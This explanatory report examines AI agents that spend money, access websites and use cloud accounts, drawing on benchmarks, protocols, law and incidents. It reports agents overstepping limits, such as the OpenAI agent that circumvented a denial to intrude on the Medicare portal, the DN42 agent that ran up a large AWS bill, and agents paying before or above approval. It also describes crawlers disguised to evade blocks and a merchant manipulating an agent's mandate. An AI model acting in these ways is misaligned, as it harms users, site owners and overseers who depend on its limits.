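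Newer models still make mistakes with sellers. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy information for financial decisions with a digital currency tied to the dollar. On 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, three models passed 79 without payment or budget errors, but nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these incidents. The researchers work for BlockRun, a company with an interest in agent payments, and buying data differs somewhat from buying goods such as shoes. Still, a bank or a spending tool could catch many of these errors without understanding the purchase.

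### What the user signs

When an agent makes an ordinary online purchase, neither the shop nor the bank can tell what the user asked it to do. Agent payment schemes try to fix this by including a signed record of the user's consent with the purchase. Google developed one such scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these records mandates. One covers the goods and another covers the payment. If the user is present, they see the final basket and sign for it. If the agent will shop alone, the user signs "open" mandates, which set limits before the agent finds something to buy. According to Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained*, the payment limits can include a budget, a range of amounts, approved payees, dates, and how often the agent may repeat the purchase.

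An unattended purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent works out the task and drafts the open mandates. A separate program that contains no language model shows them to the user and collects the signature. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so that another agent cannot use them.
2. The agent shops, and the merchant sends it a signed statement of the basket and price. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket with its own key.
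3. The agent sends the payment mandate and the user's limits to the company that holds the card details, and in some cases to the card network. They check that the payment fits the limits, and the company releases a payment credential.
4. The merchant checks the basket against the mandate for the goods and takes the payment. The merchant and its payment processor issue signed receipts.

The merchant sees what the agent is buying and any of the user's limits that apply to it. The card network sees the payment mandate, which contains a hash of the basket. This short code changes if anyone alters the basket's contents, but it does not reveal them. In an earlier version of AP2, which PayPal describes for developers, the network and the card issuer can also see from the payment mandate that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

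These records could settle disputes over whether the user signed the limits, whether the purchase stayed within them, or whether the merchant changed the basket afterwards. They also protect an honest merchant from a customer who wanted the goods and later blames the agent.

Signed AP2 mandates are much weaker evidence of what the user meant than of what the user signed, because the agent drafts the limits. If Fowler had signed a mandate for a dozen eggs at up to $35, the $31.43 order would have passed every check. If he had signed nothing, a shop that followed AP2 would have refused the order. AP2 also cannot show whether the goods arrived or were of acceptable quality, and its specification leaves dispute resolution to others.

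A merchant can also try to influence the limits before the user signs them. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, demonstrates this with a $50 camera. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need an allowance of up to $80. The agent's own consent check has become lax, so the agent writes $80 into the mandate and the user approves it. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera, and all the signatures are valid. The analysis recommends showing the user the exact maximum and pointing out when the mandate names no payee.

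None of this helps with a browser agent that clicks through an ordinary checkout and pays with a saved card, as Operator did.

### Single-use cards, limits and confirmations

Many banks and card companies issue virtual card numbers, some of which work for only one payment. A single-use number blocks repeat charges and is of little use to a fake shop that steals it. It can't stop the first unwanted purchase, though, and it doesn't help if the agent can use another card saved in the same shop account, so the user also has to remove the saved cards.

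A per-purchase limit can restrict how much an agent spends on an item. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, even models that otherwise bought almost anything nearly always stopped when an item cost 120% of the shopper's stated limit. Below the limit, price had little effect on their purchases. Under the neutral and more permissive instructions, the models together bought 91% to 99% of the time, whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit. Users should therefore set the limit at the amount they are willing to lose. Having the card issuer enforce the limit is safer still, because it then applies even if the model ignores it.

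The agent also needs a limit on total spending. With only a $50 limit per purchase, it can spend $1,000 in 20 purchases, whereas a single-use card with the same limit would stop at $50. A very tight limit can block purchases the user wants, since a substitution or a tip may change a grocery bill. But a $20 limit would have stopped the agent from buying Fowler's eggs.

Of these measures, only confirmation prompts let a person notice the wrong size, an unfamiliar shop or an unwanted donation, but an unattended purchase then has to wait until somebody answers.

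To reduce the number of questions, Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model read the product information before each purchase and require confirmation if the information didn't settle the shopper's main concern. Under the most permissive instruction, this prevented every purchase based on weak information and required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had asked every time. Their test cases stated the relevant information clearly, and real product pages would be harder. They also gave the models a short written summary of each person's preferences. Unauthorised purchases fell for all 16 models but remained between 11% and 48%.

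A model may also act before it receives approval. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, required approval for the exact action and amount before certain payments. Among attempts in which the agent made such a payment, Gemini broke the rule in 17 of 64, OpenAI's Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67. One Gemini run transferred $51,800 with approval for only $43,650, although it had read that its revised request was still pending. Some violations look harmless, such as five Sol payments that were $20.47 too low, but in 31 of the 41 the agent had no prior approval. It would be better for the payment software to hold the money until approval arrives than to rely on the model to wait.

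For small routine purchases, a single-use card with a low limit is probably the best protection for an unattended agent, as long as the shop account has no other card saved. Larger purchases can wait for the user's approval.

### Who bears the loss

If an agent buys the wrong thing, contract law governs whether the shop must take it back, and payment law governs whether the bank must return the money.

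The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as an automated means of acting without a person's review, which fits an unattended shopping agent well. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

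A shop would argue that this person is the user, who started the agent and signed it in. Someone in Fowler's position could answer that he had authorised only a search. The uniform act lets individuals escape a mistake only if they made it themselves while dealing with the other side's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to correct it. This exception would probably not help here, because the user's own agent made the mistake and most shops display the order before payment.

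For debit cards and bank transfers, the user's claim against the bank depends on Regulation E. An older edition, *12 C.F.R. Part 205*, defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority", from which the consumer receives no benefit. The law limits the consumer's loss from such a transfer, usually to $50 after prompt notice of a lost or stolen card. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The current text, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account.

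If Fowler had used a debit card, he could plausibly have said that Operator had no actual authority to buy. But he received the eggs, which would make it harder to claim that he got no benefit. The exclusion is a bigger problem. Under the official commentary in *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, if a consumer gives a family member or co-worker a card and authority to use it, and that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer bears the whole loss until they notify the bank. A bank would say that a user who willingly gives an agent access is in the same position.

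The comparison is imperfect because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the user's tool, which would mean the user made the transfer, or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received access. The user loses under either reading. The user's better argument is that signing in to a grocery site is different from handing over the means of access to a bank account. Goldberg and Lynham think it is unclear how the exclusion applies to AI agents.

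A user has a stronger case if the agent was hijacked, as when Zenity made Atlas place an Amazon order. The attacker had no authority, and the user gets no benefit from goods sent to somebody else. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if a person obtained the access device by fraud. The bank would probably reply that the attacker never obtained the device, because the user willingly gave it to the agent that paid.

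No American court appears to have decided whether Regulation E's exclusion applies to an AI agent, whether a hijacking changes the answer, or whether a user must pay a shop for something the agent bought against instructions. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who worried about the lack of legal certainty when an agent's payment goes wrong. An amendment submitted in June to the House Rules Committee (2026) would replace the term "unauthorized" transfer with "unauthorized or fraudulently induced". Such wording might help after a hijacking, but it would do little for a user whose agent made a mistake.

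Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the buyer had no actual, implied or *apparent* authority. This test is in one way harder on the user, because an agent inside the user's own account may well appear to have authority. But cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or differed from what the shop agreed to deliver, whoever placed the order.

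The agent's developer might also have a bank's duty to investigate errors. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a company counts as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. A developer that gave its users a wallet for their agents could meet this definition, though one that only operates a browser probably would not. This also seems to be untested.

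Some card companies may fill the gap voluntarily. In April 2026 American Express promised to protect cardholders against charges caused by an agent's error, according to PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents*. The terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce* limit this protection to US credit cards and registered agents, and require that the company has received the purchase intent the cardholder authenticated. A browser agent buying from an ordinary online shop would not qualify. When the protection was announced, cardholders still had to approve the payment themselves, according to the Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026).

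The European Union's default rules favour the user more. Under its second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, and a record that someone used the card does not necessarily prove consent. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that a user who gives an agent their security codes is grossly negligent, and the EU's highest court does not seem to have ruled on this either.

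European rules also make some unwanted purchases harder to complete. Payers must approve most online payments with two forms of identification, and the approval is tied to the amount and the payee. Exceptions include small sums and trusted payees. This requirement often works as a confirmation prompt that the agent's developer cannot switch off, although a user who approves without reading has probably authorised the payment. European consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, while American federal law provides no such general right. The European right would not have covered the eggs, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly.

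## Scraping and access that websites forbid

A website's owner may object to what an agent does even when the user approves. Many sites forbid scraping, the automated collection of data from their pages, and some now forbid AI agents altogether. An agent can also get into files that were never public, as one of OpenAI's agents did on an Australian government website in June 2026 while looking for figures on medical spending.

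### How an agent's visit differs from a crawler's or a person's

A search engine's crawler is a program that fetches pages to build an index. It runs in the search company's data centre, usually gives its name with each request (Google's is Googlebot), and doesn't sign in. Most site owners welcome it because the search engine sends them readers. A human visitor uses a browser, is often signed in, reads at human speed, and sees the advertisements.

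To a website, an agent in the user's own browser looks much like the user. Its requests come from the same internet address and carry the same cookie, so it can see the user's order history and subscribers-only articles. But it can run all night and open dozens of pages in the time a person takes to read one.

Other agents, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, run on the developer's computers. Chatbots also often fetch a page from a data centre to answer a single question. The user may hardly notice where the agent runs, but a site owner can recognise the developer's IP addresses more easily, and the location may also matter in American law.

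Browsers and crawlers identify themselves with an unverified line of text called the user-agent string. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can copy another program's string, and that an agent built on an ordinary browser may have an innocent reason to present itself as that browser, since some pages would otherwise display badly.

### What a site can use to refuse

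The oldest tool for restricting crawlers is robots.txt, a text file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may fetch. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and obeys the rules that apply to it. Under the official standard, published in 2022, these rules are not a form of access authorisation, and a crawler that ignores them still gets the pages. It is also unclear whether the rules cover agents. An ordinary browser never checks robots.txt when a person types in an address, and Google tells site owners that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file.

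Terms of service can forbid things that the site cannot detect. But as a contract, they normally bind only those who have agreed to them. A shop's customers usually agreed when they opened their accounts, but the company that makes the agent may not have. The site's owner can close the customer's account or sue, usually after the agent's visit is over.

Rate limits cap the number of requests from one address or account in a given period. They work whether the visitor is a person or a program, and can stop a single runaway agent from overloading a server. They are less effective against the combined load of many agents. Suppose 10,000 shoppers each send an agent to compare 50 product pages instead of opening five themselves. The shop then serves 500,000 pages instead of 50,000, even though no single account made an unusual number of requests.

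Human-verification tests, or CAPTCHAs, require visitors to tick a box or pick out pictures. OpenAI designed Operator to hand these tests to the user, which would halt an unattended run. But in July 2025 Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT's agent had ticked a box to confirm that it was not a robot. Even a test that works shows only that a person was present at that moment, and it annoys human visitors.

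A login wall is the strongest of these barriers against visitors without an account, but it doesn't stop an agent in a logged-in session. It does tie the agent's activity to an account that the site can suspend.

### Server load, lost income and personal data

The best measurements of server load concern crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and video had grown 50% since January 2024, largely because of automated collection. Bots made about 35% of page views but caused 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them, while bots also fetch obscure pages that must come from the central servers. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, found that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, costing it more than $5,000.

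Most of that traffic probably came from companies collecting training data. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, reported that visits on behalf of a user grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, though from a much lower level than visits to collect training data. Cloudflare can count only the visits it recognises, and an agent in the user's own browser may look like a person. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of the load from browser agents.

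Scraping can also deprive a site of income. Cloudflare calculated that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 38,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic sent back to a website. A publisher that relies on advertising earns very little from that crawling. Newspapers set subscription prices on the assumption that people read a few articles a day, but an agent signed in as a subscriber might copy years of the archive overnight. The harm is much less clear if the agent only summarises the morning's news for a paying subscriber.

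The third harm is to privacy. An agent that gathers profiles or contact lists collects data about people without their knowledge, and its developer may also receive data about the user. Perplexity's Comet browser sends screenshots to the company's servers, and a screenshot of a shop account may show addresses and past orders. In a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that credentials stay on users' own devices.

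Perplexity also faces a proposed class action, filed on November 27, 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Comet sent the company the full address of every page they visited, even after they switched off its access to their browsing history and when they weren't using the assistant. Page addresses can contain search terms. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that no court or independent investigation has confirmed the allegations.

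### The Medicare portal

Access to material that was never public is usually the most serious of the four harms. The agent in the Australian case was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending.

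Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal denied it access to some information, the agent looked for a way around the restriction.

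The agent found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back, as a security tester might do to check whether a server can be altered. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. Australian officials said the portal held only aggregated statistics.

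No outsider seems to have manipulated the agent, and nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). This is a clear case of an agent causing harm on its own initiative. The agent had a legitimate question to answer and apparently treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around.

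The accounts differ on what else the model did. Officials said its visits to three other government websites involved only authorised access to public information. That is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at the Institute, unless the officials were counting only what the model obtained.

Nobody stopped the agent, and the Australian government didn't learn of the intrusion for almost three months. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

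Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the case later that month, criticised OpenAI for the delay, and said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. Both concerns seem fair. The server had a flaw that a human attacker could have used, but OpenAI had let a model without normal safeguards access live government websites, and learned what it had done only by reviewing the records afterwards.

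### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

The Medicare agent clearly went too far. People disagree much more about an agent that opens a page its user could have opened by hand, on a site whose operator has said it doesn't want agents.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to reach websites that had forbidden them. Customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, put up robots.txt files that excluded all bots, and asked Perplexity's service about the sites. The service answered with details of their content. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, further requests came from software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.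 Cloudflare estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. When it ran a similar test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's software read robots.txt and stopped.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawlers with assistants. A crawler collects pages in advance to build a database, while an assistant fetches a page when a user asks about it. Perplexity said that it didn't store the pages its assistant fetched or train on them. It also said that most of the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

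If Perplexity was right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's traffic estimate was badly wrong. But the test did not depend on that estimate. Perplexity's service described pages on sites whose owner had refused all bots, and it could hardly have learned about those pages without visiting them. Perplexity's better argument is that the person running the test had asked about those sites, so the visits were a response to a user. That may excuse ignoring robots.txt, a file written for crawlers, but it doesn't explain why a request would appear to come from Chrome after a site has blocked Perplexity by name. Cloudflare had a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells tools for blocking bots and had just begun to let sites charge crawlers for access.

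### American computer-access law

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from the 1980s. It forbids obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or by going beyond the access one has. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and a victim with losses of at least $5,000 in a year can sue.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. His department's rules forbade this, but his job gave him access to the database, and the court held that he had not violated the CFAA. Under the court's "gates-up-or-down" test, someone who is entitled to access part of a computer doesn't violate the act by using that access for an improper purpose. The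 court left undecided whether only technical barriers determine who is entitled to access or whether contracts and policies can too.

A public web page has no gate in this sense. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the data company hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA by scraping LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view. But LinkedIn had also sued for breach of contract, and the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment to end the case.

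Users have permission to log in to their own accounts, but it is less clear whether they can extend that permission to somebody else. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) suggests that the site can override them. Power ran a service that combined people's social media accounts and, with its users' consent, had messages sent through Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that a site can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with it. Amazon relied on this case when it sued Perplexity.

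### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. On August 19, 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past the barrier, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how Comet identified itself. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

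Amazon argued that customers could let Comet into their accounts but could not permit it to enter Amazon's computers, and that Amazon had repeatedly refused that permission. It also argued that a hidden agent makes security risks harder to manage, and that Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add an item to a delivery already on its way to them. Perplexity answered that people have a right to choose their own assistant. It said Amazon mostly wanted to protect its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs", as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes it.

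On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect because the appeals court suspended it on March 16, a day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union then warned in a brief that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. According to Stockopedia, he said that much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy.

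On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* because it found Amazon unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. Following *Van Buren*, the judges took access to mean entering a computer system. When someone uses Comet, the browser on that person's machine requests the page from Amazon. The assistant then sends a screenshot to Perplexity's servers, which return the next instruction. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's own computers never contacted Amazon's. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or company, so the judges treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

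This let them avoid deciding whether the user's permission is enough. They distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook. They also applied the rule that courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal law in favour of the accused, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers guilty of helping Perplexity hack a shop.

The ruling is narrow. The judges said that different evidence might show that Perplexity controlled the assistant so closely that the company itself entered Amazon's servers. They did not consider other kinds of legal claim, and Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms with customers. The reasoning might not protect a cloud browser like OpenAI's, which contacts the website from the developer's own computers. If it does not, two products that do the same job for the same user could have different legal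 status because of where the browser runs.

It also leaves a gap for agents that break in on their own initiative. If an agent is only a tool, the person or company using it is the one who gains access. But the CFAA covers only intentional access, and OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did in Australia. Australian law would govern that case, but an American court could face the same problem. One of the judges asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent. The opinion does not resolve that question, though a negligence claim would not require proof of intent.

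Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns which computers contacted Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that point.

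At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had narrowed the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, which means only that Amazon may try to prove them (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

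In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the terms of service they had agreed to. Amazon compared agents to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

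The food delivery comparison fits a company whose business is reselling Amazon's service better than it fits a customer who wants help with a purchase. Perplexity has the stronger argument that a person who may open a page may use software to do so, but its argument for not disclosing the software is weaker. A shop dealing with fraud, errors and overloaded servers has good reasons to want to know when a program is using an account. But Amazon sells its own shopping agents, so it also has a good reason to turn away competitors that identify themselves.

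### Personal data in Europe

In the European Union, the main constraint on scraping is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects information about identifiable people even if they have published it themselves. A company that collects such information needs a legal basis, must usually tell the people concerned, and should collect no more than its purpose requires. In 2024, Dutch regulators fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs taken from the internet.

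Scraping public profiles, as hiQ did, could therefore comply with the CFAA and still break European law. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so somebody who asks an agent to find an old friend's address is probably exempt. A recruiter who leaves an agent to collect thousands of profiles overnight would not be, and their firm would be responsible even if the agent chose which profiles to take.

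European copyright law also gives machine-readable refusals some force. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, and for online content the reservation must be machine-readable. A rule in robots.txt may qualify, in which case a crawler that ignores it may be copying illegally, even though the file doesn't technically block access.

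### Signed identification and its limits

Sites and developers could at least avoid disputes over who sent a request if providers cryptographically signed their agents' requests. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google are drafting a standard for this, called Web Bot Auth, through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The agent's provider signs requests with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

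In the September 2026 draft by Meunier and Major, a visit goes as follows:

1. The provider publishes its public key at a secure web address, which serves as the agent's identity.
2. Before each request, the agent signs a few items with the private key. They include the name of the website or the full address of the page, the web address of the public key, an identifier for the key, and the times between which the signature is valid.
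3. The agent sends the request with the signature, a list of what it covers, and the web address of the key.
4. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature and the expiry time. It must confirm that the key belongs to that particular address, because otherwise one provider could pass for another.
5. The website decides whether to serve the page, slow the agent down or refuse it.

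Unlike a user-agent string, a valid signature is hard to forge. It proves that somebody holding a key published at that address signed those items. The minimum signature covers the website's name but not the page or the contents of the request, so someone who intercepts it could reuse it elsewhere on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours and lets agents sign more of the request.

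According to Nati Elimelech's *web-bot-auth*, OpenAI already uses the system to sign Operator's requests, and Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud division and the hosting company Vercel can verify signatures. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), would let a provider publish a card stating its agent's purpose and how many requests to expect. One of the three works for Amazon.

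Meunier and Major acknowledge that a site receiving a valid signature must still find out who runs the agent and whether it is harmless, then decide whether to allow the request. The signature also does not identify the user or prove that the user asked for the visit, and an agent hijacked by a prompt injection would still sign its requests. In the Medicare portal case, the Australians could have used signed requests to identify whose agent was in their logs, but signatures would not have fixed the vulnerability in the server.

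If Perplexity's agent had identified itself, Amazon could have refused it more easily. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that expects sites to turn its agent away has little reason to sign. Sites could encourage signing by giving signed agents better access, but an unsigned agent in the user's own browser may still pass for the user.

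## How an agent runs up a cloud bill

Websites may try to keep agents out, but cloud companies accept them as customers. If a request carries a valid credential and the account is within its limits, the provider starts the machine and calculates the cost later. In May 2026, an agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in about a day. Its operator noticed from the credit card charges.

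### From the request to the card charge

An operator has several chances to stop the spending, but the most familiar budget tools act only near the end of this sequence:

1. The agent requests a machine and presents its credential. The cloud checks what the credential permits and whether the account is within its quota, the most machines or processors it may run at once. If either check fails, the cloud refuses and nobody owes anything.
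2. The cloud starts the machine and begins to meter it. It also logs the request, usually within minutes, so an alert on the creation of machines can go out almost at once. From here on, a timer can shut the machine down.
3. The cloud turns the meter readings into billing data. On AWS this can take up to 24 hours, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*.
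4. A budgeting tool compares the billing data with a threshold that the operator chose. If spending has passed the threshold, the tool sends an alert or takes some action the operator set up in advance.
5. The cloud charges the card.

The delay in step 3 is the billing lag. Suppose an operator sets an alert at $500 and the agent then starts 128 GPUs at $2 an hour each. Spending passes $500 in just under two hours. With a 24-hour lag, the alert arrives about 26 hours after the start, when the agent has spent about $6,600.

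The budgeting tool can add a further delay. According to AWS documentation quoted by Logan Kelly, whose company Waxell sells controls for agents, AWS's Budgets tool updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. AWS also warns that costs may keep rising after the customer gets the notification. Customers can set the tool to revoke permission to create more resources once spending passes the threshold. This is better than an email, but it relies on the same late data and doesn't by itself stop machines that are already running.

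These billing delays did little harm when a person started each machine and had some idea of what it cost. Magnus Eriksson, a cloud architect who used to work at AWS, wrote in a LinkedIn comment quoted by InfoQ that AWS should make its billing at least "semi realtime".

Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026, AWS told a customer who had never paid more than two cents a month that he owed $1.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *AWS billing goes haywire* (2026). AWS blamed an error in the unit prices behind its estimates. An automatic shutdown tied to those estimates could have taken down a healthy service.

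### How large the loss can get

If the number of machines stays constant, the most an operator can lose is

loss = hourly price × number of machines × hours until stopped + data transfer.

The quota is the ceiling on the number of machines. With one GPU per machine at $2 an hour, the price SkyPilot assumed for an H100, the formula gives the following losses before data transfer:

| Time until somebody or something stops the machines | 16 GPUs | 128 GPUs |
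|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $5 | $43 |
| 24 hours | $768 | $6,144 |
| 72 hours (a long weekend) | $2,304 | $18,432 |

GPU prices vary widely between clouds and processor types, and the loss rises in proportion to the price. At $4 per GPU per hour, running 128 GPUs over a 72-hour long weekend would cost $36,864.

The hours until stopped include the time for a warning to arrive and the time for someone to act on it. A creation alert that arrives in five minutes saves nothing if the operator is asleep for the next eight hours, unless it also triggers an automatic response.

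A quota limits how many machines run at once, but not how long they run. Clouds often set separate quotas for different regions and types of processor, so the overall limit can be the sum of several quotas. Operators who raise a quota for one large job should lower it afterwards, or the next agent will have the same limit for a job that may need only one GPU.

Data transfer is a small cost in most training runs because they send little data out of the cloud. It can become the largest cost when an agent's job is to send traffic, as it did in the AWS case.

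### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members link their machines over private connections and practise the routing methods that internet providers use. On May 9, 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site that hosts DN42's registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message, in which the writer claimed to be "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted an index of the network. The agent asked an administrator to register it because its instructions kept it from writing code in repositories. It gave a deadline of the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

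The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request. When it answered that it couldn't write code without its user's permission, they told it to ask its user.

Some members worried in the network's chat channel that an "index" meant a port scan, in which a program contacts many ports on each machine to see which services answer. Lan Tian writes that scans are fairly common on DN42 and that many members don't object to them. But members who run scans usually announce them first, let others opt out, and keep the request rate reasonable.

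According to InfoQ, the agent had full access to the operator's AWS account and decided that the job needed five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth. It added load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. It planned to scan "at 20 Gbps with redundancy and fail-over capacity". Such a scan could easily have overwhelmed the small rented servers that most DN42 members use to run their part of the network.

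The plan made little sense, because the large servers were unnecessary for scanning DN42's main range of older-style (IPv4) addresses and far too slow to scan its newer (IPv6) range. The IPv4 range has about 262,000 addresses. Trying 1,000 ports on each takes about 262 million small packets, which an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can send in about half an hour. The IPv6 range has 2^120 addresses, and trying one port on each would take more than 10^21 years at 20 gigabits per second. Members of the community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

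The agent then made the plan more expensive by repeating it. It had described its servers in a template for CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds everything the template lists. Users who change a template normally apply it to their existing resources, which AWS then updates. This agent apparently created a new set of resources each time and left the old ones running.

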